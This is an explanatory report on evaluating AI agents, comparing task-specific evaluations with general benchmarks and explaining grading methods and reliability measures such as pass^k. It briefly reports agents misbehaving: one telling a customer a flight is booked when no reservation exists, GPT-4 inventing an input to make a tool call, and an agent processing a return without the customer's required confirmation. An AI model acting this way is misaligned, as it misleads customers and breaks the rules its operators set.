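# Task-specific evaluation of AI agents and the reliability of their tool use

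## What is being compared: agents, benchmarks and reliability in use

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result. This repeats until the task ends or a stopping rule halts it. Companies now use agents for customer support, programming and research. An agent can change records and spend money, so the people who deploy one want to know beforehand how often it will succeed. They can consult a general capability benchmark, which is a public test meant to compare models across many uses, or build a task-specific evaluation, whose cases, tools, rules and scoring come from the one job they have in mind. Building an evaluation takes time and expertise, so it matters whether it predicts the agent's success on that job better than a general benchmark does.

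### One run of a bank's support agent

Suppose a customer writes to her bank that she has lost her debit card and wants it frozen and replaced. The bank's support agent consists of a language model and a scaffold. The model takes in text and produces text, and cannot open a database or order anything on its own. The scaffold is the software around the model: the prompts, tool definitions, memory, retries and stopping rules. The tools can confirm a customer's identity, look up a card, search the bank's rules, cancel a card and order a replacement.

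The scaffold gives the model the customer's message, its instructions and a description of each tool. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters. This first call requests the identity check, using the customer's name and date of birth. The scaffold runs the check and returns the tool result, which confirms her identity. A second call looks up the card and shows that it is active and that someone bought something with it this morning. A third call searches the bank's rules. The bank may freeze a lost card only if nobody has used it since the loss; otherwise it must cancel the card. It may send a replacement only to an address that has been on file for at least thirty days, as this customer's has. The model therefore explains why it can't freeze the card, gets her agreement, calls the cancellation tool and then the ordering tool,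 and tells her when to expect the new card.

The trajectory of this run is the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. The final state is what the run leaves behind in the bank's systems: one cancelled card, one order for a new card, the right address, and nothing else altered. What the agent says in the trajectory may not match the final state. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent that tells a customer her flight is booked when the database may hold no reservation. End-to-end success means that the whole task ended in the required state, so a run that leaves the old card working fails even if the conversation was polite and well reasoned.

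*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated bank called τ-Banking. In one example, a customer who has lost a wallet asks for a freeze when the rules require a cancellation. The agent has to search roughly 700 documents for the rules and for some of its own tools. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Nubank, a real bank with more than 100 million users. Support agents of this kind typically have between 5 and 15 tools. When a card never arrives, Nubank's routine is to fetch the delivery data, ask questions that depend on the type of address, and then offer a new card.

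Nubank's engineers also build their action tools so that a repeated call has no further effect. Otherwise, a model that retries after a timeout could send the customer two cards. Success in the missing-card job therefore depends partly on software that no language model wrote or chose.

### What makes a test general or task-specific

*How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (OpenAI, 2025) separates "frontier evals", which measure how well OpenAI's models do in different domains, from "contextual evals", which a firm makes for a particular product or workflow. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted separate guidance for each kind. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers benchmarks that run automatically, while *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's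 own goals.

Evaluations between these extremes can differ independently in where their cases come from, what counts as success, and whether they test the model alone or the whole system.

Test cases may come from public material, from an invented company in the right industry, or from the deploying firm's own records. The table arranges some known tests by how much they differ from the missing-card job, based on descriptions by Anthropic and by Shi and colleagues.

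| Test | Where the cases come from | What counts as success | Distance from the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Reported faults in popular Python projects | The failing software tests pass and no working one breaks | Far: no customer and no bank rules |
| WebArena | Tasks in a web browser | The right page, plus the right stored records where the task changes data | Far, though it does check real effects |
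| τ-bench | Simulated customers of shops and airlines | The correct end state | Middling: similar work, other rules and tools |
| τ-Banking | An invented bank and simulated customers | The correct final state of the bank's database | Near: the same trade, but not this bank |
| The bank's own suite | Its own past requests, tools and rules | Whatever the bank requires of the job | None intended |

How close a benchmark is to a tailored evaluation depends on what the agent is used for. For a firm whose agent fixes bugs in open-source Python packages, SWE-bench Verified is close to a tailored evaluation, while τ-Banking is far from one.

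Agent tests differ in what they count as success, and *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) sorts existing tests on this basis. ToolBench and APIBench check whether an agent called the correct function with valid parameters, whereas SWE-bench, WebArena, the general-assistance test GAIA and τ-bench check for the correct end state. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the τ-Banking tasks, also requires the agent to have told the customer every required fact, and gives zero to a conversation cut off before its end. A live product may use a different standard. In the running example in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a support agent succeeds when the problem is resolved with no hand-off to a person and no further contact from the customer within seven days. These standards can't simply be ranked by strictness, because a bank customer may make no further contact either because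 her card arrived or because she gave up and moved her money.

The remaining axis is the easiest to overlook, because "agent" can mean either the model or the model together with its scaffold. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define agent evaluations as tests of whether models can use tools in a loop of many turns. Anthropic holds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions.

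The same tasks can be used to test either a model or a complete system. One team can run τ-bench with a standard scaffold and swap models in and out, while another can run it with the scaffold it means to deploy. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that the difference matters because some models work unusually well with some scaffolds. This fit is part of what a bank choosing a complete system wants to measure, but it is measurement error for a researcher who wants to rank the models themselves.

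### Deployed reliability

Deployed reliability is how often and how consistently an agent does its job for real users, and how severe its failures are. The idea comes from engineering. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) cites the international standard, under which a reliable item can "perform as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is therefore meaningless without a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence.

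The definition of failure for the missing-card agent has to cover both a card that never arrives and a card sent to the right address after the agent skipped the identity check, even though the database looks correct in the second case. The operating conditions include who writes to the agent, what language they use, and which tools are running. According to Pan and colleagues, a new model, prompt, rule or tool means retesting whatever it affects, because the old results came from a different system.

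Capability, unlike reliability, is what an agent can do when it gets a fair chance. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) illustrates the difference with an agent that can book a flight. Knowing that it can do so doesn't tell us what share of 1,000 bookings will succeed when customers phrase the request in different ways and the airline's software sometimes fails. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) accepts that the usual score, the success rate on a single attempt, is suitable for measuring capability, but argues that production use needs other measures. One of these is pass^k, the chance that all k runs of the same task succeed.

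*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It points out that a highly capable system can be unreliable, while a weaker one can be dependable within its limits. For example, a modest agent that replaces lost cards at domestic addresses and passes everything else to staff might be dependable.

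An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks fail. Suppose a bank has two agents that each succeed 90% of the time. One fails only when the customer is abroad, and always does then, while the other fails at random. The bank can route customers abroad to its staff and trust the first agent with the rest, but it can't do the same with the second. Researchers at Princeton University make this point about accuracy scores in general. They add that 90% may be enough for an agent whose work a person checks but too low for one that acts alone.

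However, nobody observes deployed reliability directly, so firms record proxies for it. Gupta and colleagues use the self-service rate, the share of requests resolved without a person, and a satisfaction score that customers give right after the conversation. They warn that the two measures conflict, since a bank can raise satisfaction by sending hard cases straight to its staff, which lowers the self-service rate.

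Hand-offs to a person are scored inconsistently. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person, but the same hand-off is a miss under the self-service rate. A test may therefore predict one live measure well and another badly, so any claim that it "predicts deployment" should name the measure.

### Level, ranking and change

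It should also name the kind of prediction. A forecast of level predicts the success rate itself, such as whether an agent that handles 90 of 100 test cases will handle about 90 of 100 real ones. A bank with 10,000 missing-card requests a month needs this number to decide whether to launch and how many staff to keep, because a success rate of 80% instead of 90% means a thousand more customers with a problem each month. A forecast of ranking predicts the order of competing agents, which a buyer needs when choosing between two offers. A forecast of change predicts how an alteration, such as a revised prompt or a new model, will affect a single agent. The team that maintains the agent most often has to decide whether to make this kind of alteration.

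A test can rank agents correctly but be wrong about their success rates and about whether a change helps. Suppose agent A scores 90% on the bank's test and agent B scores 80%, but with real customers A succeeds 75% of the time and B 65%. The ranking is right, but the test overstates both success rates by 15 percentage points. The team then rewrites A's prompt, which raises its test score to 93% but lowers its success rate with real customers to 74%. A is still the better agent, but a team relying on the test would keep a harmful change.

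One cause of such a pattern is a simulated customer who is more patient and better organised than real ones. If this makes the job easier for every agent by the same amount, the scores are too high but the ranking is still correct. Hardy and colleagues set this out as a general rule for conditions that shift all competitors equally. If the simulated customer suits one agent more than another, such as an agent that asks few questions, the ranking may also be wrong.

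A forecast of change is technically a ranking of two versions of the same agent, but it deserves separate treatment because the differences are usually small and the team has often made the change with the test cases in mind. It also requires different evidence. Schultzberg, of the streaming company Spotify, notes that developers usually validate a test by showing that its grader agrees with people about single outputs, or that it ranks a set of models as people would. Neither shows that an improvement on the test goes with an improvement for users. To learn that, a team needs a set of past changes, with the effect of each measured both on the test and for users.

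### Why either kind of test might forecast better

General benchmarks are available before the bank has built anything, and outsiders can inspect them. NIST recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations that are short of time, expertise or resources, but concedes that they cannot meet every aim. Anthropic mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench, a public test of work at the command line, which found that an agent could fail through no fault of its own if a task did not say where to save a file but the grader expected it in one particular place. A bank's private test suite may contain the same sort of fault, and the people best placed to notice it are those who wrote the suite.

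Public tests also supply more cases, though mostly when several are pooled. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, uses only 50 tasks from the airline part of τ-bench and 33 from AssistantBench, a test of web tasks. But Hardy and colleagues had almost 30,000 runs from across its nine benchmarks.

*PACE* (2026) argues that repairing software requires planning, code generation and verification, all of which cheaper tests already measure, so those tests should in principle predict an agent's success. The missing-card job likewise requires careful reading, following instructions and forming tool calls correctly. If differences in these abilities account for most of the difference between agents, a general score may rank them well even if it includes no banking questions. The argument is weaker for predicting an agent's level of success, because a general score doesn't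 reflect how difficult this bank's requests are.

One reason to tailor a test is that organisations hold internal knowledge that was never in a model's training data, as *Learning on the Job* (2026) observes. The thirty-day rule about addresses is an example, and an agent may excel at tasks that need only public knowledge and still misapply that rule. A tailored test can also include the bank's actual tools, with their odd parameter names and delays, and run the scaffold that customers will use. OpenAI recommends using cases from real situations wherever possible, along with rare cases where mistakes would have serious consequences.

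Overrepresenting cases where mistakes are expensive makes a tailored suite worse at forecasting an agent's live success rate, because the forecast depends largely on the right mix of cases. Suppose that 2% of a bank's live requests involve a recent change of address, and that the agent succeeds with half of these and 95% of the others. Its live success rate is then about 94%. If changed addresses make up a fifth of the bank's test suite, the same agent scores 86%. Starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, as Anthropic suggests, also overrepresents cases the agent gets wrong. Such a suite can be very good at showing whether a repair worked, but it will understate the live success rate unless the bank knows how often each kind of case really occurs and weights the results accordingly.

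## How the two kinds of test are designed and scored

Graders of tool use may inspect a single tool call, the events during a run, the state the run leaves behind, or the quality of a finished document. According to *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), public benchmarks first graded single calls and then success in the whole task, and recent ones also check whether agents follow operating rules. Tailored tests draw on the same methods.

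### Matching a single call

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) gives a model a request and descriptions of some functions, then checks the function call the model writes. In an example from *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), the request is to work out a five-year compound return, and one of the functions calculates compound interest. The model has to choose that function and fill in the principal, interest rate and period.

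The grader converts the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function name, parameters and values, and compares the tree with a reference answer. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that this allows more variation than comparing text, because the parameters can be in a different order or format, but still checks data types strictly. It also avoids the cost and variance of an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader), which is why *Notation Matters* (2026) calls BFCL the most reproducible of its four benchmarks.

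BFCL's original categories differ in how many functions they offer and how many calls they need. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) reports that none of these categories include calls that depend on the result of another call. The bank's missing-card job has many such dependencies.

Mohammadi and colleagues warn that even on a single call, the tree comparison may miss an incorrect or invented parameter value, and they favour running the call and checking the outcome. Neither method detects when the call is right but the task still fails. If the bank's agent cancels the correct card but never orders a new one, it gets credit for the cancellation when each call is scored separately, even though the customer has no card.

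BFCL added multi-turn conversations in version 3 and web search and memory in version 4, according to the project's documentation, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. LLM Reference's *BFCL* reports that the two parts built on individual requests now make up only 20% of the overall score, while the agentic part makes up 40%. A vendor's "BFCL score" therefore means little without the version and category. The benchmark's own paper, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, reports that the best models at the time excelled at single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory and long tasks.

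### Checking milestones

In *ToolSandbox*, Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024) score an agent's intermediate steps. Their test environment, built at Apple, has 34 tools for everyday jobs such as messaging, reminders and maps. In one scenario, a simulated user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The agent learns this only when its first attempt returns a connection error, and it then has to turn the service on and try again.

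The scenario has four milestones:

1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent has searched the contacts with the correct arguments.
3. The agent has called the messaging tool with the correct arguments.
4. The message database contains the right phone number and roughly the right text.

The first two milestones may happen in either order, but both must come before the third, and the fourth comes last. The grader compares every turn of the run with every milestone and gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. The milestone score is the highest average similarity that any assignment of milestones to turns can reach while keeping the required order.

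ToolSandbox also has minefields, which are events that must not happen. One scenario deliberately withholds the current time, so any call to the tool that calculates time differences has to rest on a made-up input. GPT-4 invented a time and made the call. The rule for combining the two is

score = milestone score × (1 if the run hits no minefield, otherwise 0),

so GPT-4 got zero for the entire run.

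Milestones help show where an agent went wrong, but their average is a poor estimate of end-to-end success. An agent that turns on the service, finds the contact and stops there has met two of the four milestones, so it would score about 0.5 without sending the message. A harmful action lowers the score only if the authors anticipated it and listed it as a minefield. Wasted effort doesn't lower the score, though Lu, Holleis and colleagues count turns separately.

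### Comparing the final state: one τ-bench task

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) scores agents by comparing databases and ignores most of the trajectory. It comes from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, and has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In one shop task, the customer, Mei Davis, has received an order that includes a water bottle, a pet bed and an office chair.

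The agent gets a policy document and 15 tools, seven of which can change the shop's records. The policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return and allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The agent can look up customers, products and orders through the tools but never sees the database itself.

A language model, GPT-4 in the original version, plays Mei Davis. Its private instructions are to return the bottle and exchange the other two items for the cheapest versions, and to make both requests together. If the shop will do only one, she prefers the one that saves her more money, but she wants to be told how much each would save. She is also in debt, sad and very brief. The model playing her sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls.

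A good agent finds the order, sees that the policy doesn't allow both the return and the exchanges, and calculates that the return saves $54.04 and the exchanges $41.64. It tells her this, gets her confirmation, and processes only the return.

The task's hidden annotation contains the one call that should change the database, with the order number, the item and the payment method, plus the two amounts that the agent should mention. The reward is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

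r = r_action × r_output.

The action check passes if the final database matches the one the annotated call would produce. The output check passes if "54.04" and "41.64" both appear in the agent's messages. Only the effect on the database and the required information count, so the agent may look things up in any order and phrase its replies freely. Lu, Holleis and colleagues therefore overstate the constraint when they object that τ-bench forces the agent to match one predetermined sequence of actions.

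This kind of grading works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. If Mei's instructions didn't settle which option she prefers, two good agents could leave the database in different states, and one of them would fail. The benchmark's makers ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on a draft of the instructions, read the trajectory and tightened the wording, repeating this until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates. They concede that tuning the instructions with one model's agent may have introduced some bias. Later audits still found errors in the tasks.

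Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the grader can miss policy violations. If the agent issues the return without asking Mei to confirm it, the agent breaks the policy but still gets a reward of 1 because the database is correct. Hand-offs are also hard to score. The agent has a tool for transferring the customer to a person, but a transfer changes no record, so when the goal is an unchanged database, the action check can't distinguish a sensible hand-off from giving up.

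How much a test measures rule-following also depends on the rules. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, because most of the shop's rules are close to common sense. On the airline tasks, which have unusual baggage and fare rules, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Any firm can repeat this experiment on its own test suite. If removing the rules hardly changes the score, the suite is a poor measure of whether the agent follows them.

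### Tasks in which the customer also has to act

The customer in τ-bench only talks, but a phone company's customer may also have to restart a handset or turn off airplane mode. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecoms domain in which the simulated user has 30 tools for operating a mock phone. The agent can change the customer's account, but it has to talk the customer through any steps on the handset.

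Barres and colleagues also build the tasks differently, from small faults that are each defined by three sets of functions. Initialisation functions create the fault, for example by turning on airplane mode. Solution functions are the tool calls that repair it, and assertion functions test whether the repair worked, for example by checking that the phone has service. A program combines compatible faults into 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues select 114. The program confirms that each task passes its assertions only after all the solution steps are complete. The number of faults in a task is a rough measure of its difficulty.

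The benchmark supports five kinds of check, including plain-language statements such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue", but the telecoms tasks use only assertions. This makes scoring more lenient than comparing whole databases would. An agent that needlessly switched on roaming while fixing another fault could still pass if no assertion mentions roaming.

The design does allow a comparison that isn't possible with τ-bench. Barres and colleagues first gave the agent control of every tool, including the phone's, and then ran the test again with the agent guiding a customer who operated the phone. Success fell by around 20 percentage points. A team that sees a drop like this knows that its agent can solve the problem, and should work on how the agent gives instructions.

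### Rubrics and judges

Some tasks leave no record to compare. One task in *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is to research what happened to AI agent start-ups that raised more than $100 million, including the ones that failed. An LLM judge scores the report against a rubric, a list of weighted points that the report should cover with evidence from sources. A human expert could also score the report, but more slowly and at greater expense.

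Rubrics can reward qualities that are not recorded in a database. But experts tend to judge a report as a whole, and Lu, Xu and colleagues accept that splitting that judgement into separate points loses information. They found financial reports that valued a market at $50 billion in one section and $80 billion two pages later. A rubric that marks each section separately could give both sections full credit.

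The judge also makes errors. In a check on 1,000 rubric points, it agreed with two human experts about as often as they agreed with each other, but its scores were closer to those of the more lenient expert. The judge was Claude Opus 4.6, which also scored highest in the test. Models are known to favour their own writing, so this result needs other evidence to support it. Some comes from procurement, which is marked by code and where Opus 4.6 also had the highest scores.

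The four methods can be combined. The bank could compare final databases to see whether the new card is on its way, require the identity check as an earlier milestone, and have a judge decide whether the agent explained the cancellation clearly. Ideally, it would report these results separately, so that a good score for the explanation doesn't hide a failure to send the card.

### From a company's work to a test

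*AlphaEval* gives the most detailed published account of how to turn real commercial work into an automated test. It contains 94 tasks from seven companies in six fields, and its method has four stages.

In the first stage, partner engagement, Lu, Xu and colleagues looked for companies that earn money from agents, have experts who can help define quality, and will share anonymised data. They also accepted organisations whose daily work produces suitable tasks, such as a technology publisher.

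Requirement elicitation took about a month for each company, with meetings at least once a week. A company's first request often didn't match what it needed. A clinical data firm described its job as converting Word documents into JSON, a format for structured data. The meetings showed that someone had to identify the phases of a clinical trial, extract the rules that trigger each visit, match these to fields on a form and check the constraints. The two sides then agreed which part of a long process to test and where the correct answers would come from. For a recruitment task, the answers came from the company's real interview shortlist. The bank's thirty-day address rule should come up during requirement elicitation, unless the staff find it too obvious to mention.

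Task formalisation turns each task into a package with a fixed layout, containing the request, settings such as a time limit, the input files, a scoring script and, where one exists, a reference answer. The request keeps its original vagueness, because working out what the customer means is part of the job. Removing the ambiguity, as benchmark designers tend to do and as τ-bench did, would have made the tasks unrealistically easy.

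Iterative validation means running strong agents on the draft tasks and revising the scoring with the partner. It took three or four rounds per company. Several partners raised their standards for success during this stage as the agents improved.

Scoring varies by task. In recruitment, the agent reads 24 CVs and selects six candidates, and a script compares these with the people the company chose to interview. In procurement, the agent has to find the cheapest combination that meets all the requirements from 2,000 computer board cards, and code checks the result. In software, an automated browser clicks through the finished app and tests more than ten functions. Each task uses 2.8 types of check on average.

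Lu, Xu and colleagues tested six models in four commercial scaffolds, covering 14 of the 24 possible pairings. The best pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 61.85 in Cursor, 61.31 in GitHub Copilot and 53.45 in Codex. GPT-5.2's scores ranged from 39.47 in Claude Code to 54.91 in GitHub Copilot, and it did worse in Codex, its own developer's scaffold, than in Copilot.

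They conclude that the scaffold matters as much as the model, but their numbers support this only partly. Within Codex or Copilot, changing the model moved the score by 10 or 11 points, about as much as changing the scaffold did for Opus 4.6. In Claude Code, the only scaffold they tried with all six models, the best and worst models were 25 points apart. Either way, a firm that picks a model from a leaderboard and puts it in a different scaffold may lose ten points or more.

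Small differences in the table are less reliable. Only the top pairing was run three times, with a standard deviation of 1.83 points. The published 95% interval is also ±1.83, but a standard calculation for three runs gives roughly ±4.5. Opus 4.6's scores in Claude Code and Codex differ by 11 points, too much to be noise of that size. The higher of those two scores is about three points above the model's scores in Cursor and Copilot, a difference that could be chance.

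Scores differ widely between fields, which the average of 64.41 does not show. Across all pairings, technology research averaged 62.0 and recruitment 30.0, and no agent scored above 38.91 in recruitment. All six fields count equally in the average, although one has 23 tasks and another 11. Weighting the fields by the cost of the human labour that agents would replace changes some rankings. For example, Opus 4.6 in Codex has a higher plain average than Gemini 3 Pro in Claude Code (53.45 against 50.78) but delivers slightly less estimated value.

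A company would therefore predict its own agent's reliability better from the scores on tasks closest to its work than from the total score. For a bank whose agent handles lost cards, *AlphaEval* is another public benchmark, but the bank could copy its procedure.

### A test from the company's own coding sessions

Cursor, which makes a coding tool of the same name, draws its test, CursorBench, from its engineers' own work with the product, so it did not need to recruit partners. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes Cursor Blame, a tool that traces finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it. Each match gives Cursor a realistic request and a solution that an engineer accepted.

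The requests stay as short as engineers wrote them. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* mentions one task consisting of an error trace and the word "fix", and another in which the user blames the wrong part of the program. Such requests could have many acceptable solutions, so Cursor uses agents as graders. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes one of Cursor's own models, adds that the agent being tested runs exactly as it would in production. *AlphaEval*, by contrast, runs commercial agents in containers and has trouble reproducing the software around them.

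Cursor's method also has a selection problem. Code that an engineer threw away can't be traced, so tasks found this way may leave out the requests that agents handled worst. Cursor's engineers also know the product unusually well, and their requests may differ from customers' requests. Jain reports that CursorBench rankings follow the company's live measurements more closely than public benchmarks do.

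The suite has grown quickly. Version 3.0 covered editing, restructuring code and fixing bugs, and later releases added planning, code review and advanced tool use. Version 4.0 added long tasks such as investigations and managing jobs. The current version, 4.1, revised some problems and gave agents more time. Gemini 4 Neon leads Cursor's leaderboard for version 4.1 with 65.4% at its highest effort setting.

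These updates keep the test relevant, but scores from different versions can't be compared directly. GPT-5.6 Sol, at maximum effort both times, scored 67.2% on version 3.2 and 40.9% on version 4.1. Most of the drop presumably comes from the harder tasks. A team that tracks its agent on a changing suite has to rerun the old agent on the new tasks, or it will mistake a change in the test for a change in the agent.

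CursorBench also publishes the average cost, number of tokens (the units of text that models process) and number of steps per task. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 53.4% at low effort for $4.26 a task and 61.3% at maximum effort for $48.11 a task, which is about eight points higher at about eleven times the cost. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, therefore lists each effort level separately. Time also matters when a customer is waiting. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend measuring the delay before the first words appear and, for background work, the time to the complete response.

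Private tasks offer some protection against leakage, which happens when test material gets into a model's training data. The danger for public tests is well established. Jain notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce the benchmark's reference solutions from memory. But Cursor had a leak too. Cursor says in a notice on the version 3.2 leaderboard that Grok 4.5's training accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size.

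Cursor also has a commercial interest in the results. It scores its own Composer models on its own test, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks. Composer 2 scored 17 points higher than its predecessor on CursorBench and 8 points higher on a public multilingual version of SWE-bench. This pattern could result from training for the work that Cursor's users do or from training that drifted towards the test. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that SpaceX, whose subsidiary makes the Grok models, obtained the right to buy Cursor in April 2026. SpaceX has since bought Cursor and now owns both the leaderboard and the Grok models ranked on it.

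Public benchmarks need maintenance too. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed tasks that had become too easy, and the benchmark's version numbers now show how each update affects old results. If the first digit changes, users need to rerun the agents. If the second changes, they need to regrade the stored runs, and if the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

The table compares typical cases of each kind, and individual tests depart from it.

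| | General capability benchmark | Task-specific evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of cases | Public code, invented shops and airlines, or requests that specialists write | The firm's own sessions, records and requirements |
| System under test | Usually a model in a standard scaffold | The model and scaffold that customers will use |
| Grader | Mostly code, which compares calls, milestones or final states | Code where an exact answer exists; experts, LLM judges or grading agents elsewhere |
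| Cost and time | Often secondary to the success rate; ToolSandbox counts turns separately | Part of the purchase decision; CursorBench lists dollars, tokens and steps |
| Rule breaches | τ-bench misses those that leave the database correct; ToolSandbox's minefields catch the ones its authors foresaw | The firm can check any rule it writes down, including the order of steps |
| Hand-offs to people | Rarely a separate score; τ-bench has a transfer tool but no measure of when to use it | The firm can decide for each case whether a hand-off is correct |
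| Upkeep | The maintainers replace easy or faulty tasks for everyone | The firm pays for new cases and revised standards, and reruns old agents to keep a baseline |
| Leakage | High risk once tasks and answers are public | Lower risk, though Grok 4.5 shows that private material can leak |
| Vendor bias | Outsiders can inspect the tasks, even when a vendor such as Sierra wrote them | High risk if the owner also sells the agent or model and keeps the tasks private |

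## How reliability is calculated from repeated runs

A language model's output is partly random, so an agent that replaces a lost card correctly on one run may skip the identity check on the next. Testers therefore run each task several times. There is more than one way to combine the results, and the same agent can look excellent or unusable depending on which method they use.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

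Suppose that an agent succeeds at a certain task with probability p on every run, and that no run influences another. Then, for that task,

- pass@1 = p, the chance that a single run succeeds;
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds;
- pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k runs succeed.

If p is 0.75, pass@4 is 0.996 and pass^4 is 0.32. A benchmark reports the average of these values over its tasks.

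pass@k suits work in which something can pick out the good attempt, as when a program either passes its tests or doesn't. A bank can't order four replacement cards and keep the best one, and Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work like this. In τ-bench, every repeat of a task starts from the same customer brief and the same database, so the runs differ only in what the two language models happen to write. pass^k therefore measures how well the agent copes with different conversations about one request. It doesn't cover broken tools or customers with other problems.

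The true success rate p is unknown, so testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power overestimates pass^4 on average. For example, if the bank's agent succeeds on six of eight runs of the missing-card task, this method gives (6/8)^4, or about 0.32. The success rate in a batch of eight runs can be above or below p, and an overestimate of p raises the fourth power more than an equal underestimate lowers it. If p is 0.75, the true pass^4 is 0.32, but the estimates average 0.39 over many batches.

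The unbiased estimate for c successes in n runs is

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to pick four of the eight runs, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain only successes. The estimate is 15/70, or about 0.21. The matching estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), which here equals 1, because two failures can't fill a group of four.

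An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate for any one task. With seven successes instead of six, the estimate of pass^4 rises to 0.50, and with five it drops to 0.07. These errors cancel out only over many tasks. More runs per task also help. With 15 successes in 20 runs, the estimate is 0.28, much closer to the simple method's 0.32. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, runs each of its 507 tasks 20 times.

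According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), the estimate requires that k be no larger than n and that runs of the same task be independent of each other. Runs launched together might, for example, share an overloaded server and fail together. Zhao found no clear sign that pairs of runs from the same batch agreed more often than pairs from different batches, but this check would usually miss a correlation of 0.1.

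Testers also have to decide how to count runs that crash. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts every system error as a failure. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, often restarts runs when its own infrastructure breaks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If 80 of 100 runs succeed and five crash, the score is 80% with the crashes included and 84% without them. A bank should include a crash if the component that failed will also be in the live system.

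### One average, two agents

Two agents can each score 80% on the same 100 tasks in different ways. One has an 80% chance of solving each task, while the other always solves the same 80 and never solves the remaining 20.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | 0.80 | more than 0.999 | 0.17 |
| Selective agent | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The erratic agent is the better choice if a failed attempt does no harm and something reliably detects the failure. With up to three attempts per task, it would succeed more than 99% of the time, whereas the selective agent gains nothing from retries. Fixing software that has a good set of tests is close to this situation.

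The selective agent is better when the same job recurs and every repeat has to be right, such as a nightly check of the bank's accounts. It is also better when staff can take over the tasks it fails, like the requests from customers abroad in the earlier example. If staff can't tell which tasks those are, and each customer makes one request that the agent handles once, 80% of customers get what they need from either agent, even though the erratic agent's pass^8 is only 0.17.

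*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench's successor to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^k by pass@1. For k = 8, the ratio is 0.21 for the erratic agent and 1 for the selective one. An agent that always solves the same ten tasks out of 100 also has a ratio of 1, so the ratio means little without pass@1.

Real agents fall between these extremes. On METR's tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied repeated runs of 26 AI models on METR's tasks. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% they would have expected if a task's length alone determined a model's chance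 of success.

Raising a benchmark's overall average to the kth power is therefore the wrong way to calculate pass^k. *ReliabilityBench* gives the rule that pass^k equals pass^1 to the power k when runs are independent, but this holds for a single task, not for an average over tasks of unequal difficulty. For the selective agent, it would predict a pass^8 of 0.17, when the true figure is 0.80. This estimate is too low, whereas in the missing-card example, taking the power of a single task's observed success rate gave too high a figure.

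### Errors over many steps

A common argument about long tasks uses the same multiplication. If a task has m steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability s regardless of the earlier steps, an agent completes the task with probability s^m. An agent with a 99% success rate per step completes 82% of 20-step tasks, while one with a 95% rate completes 36%. Completing 90% of them would require a success rate of about 99.5% per step.

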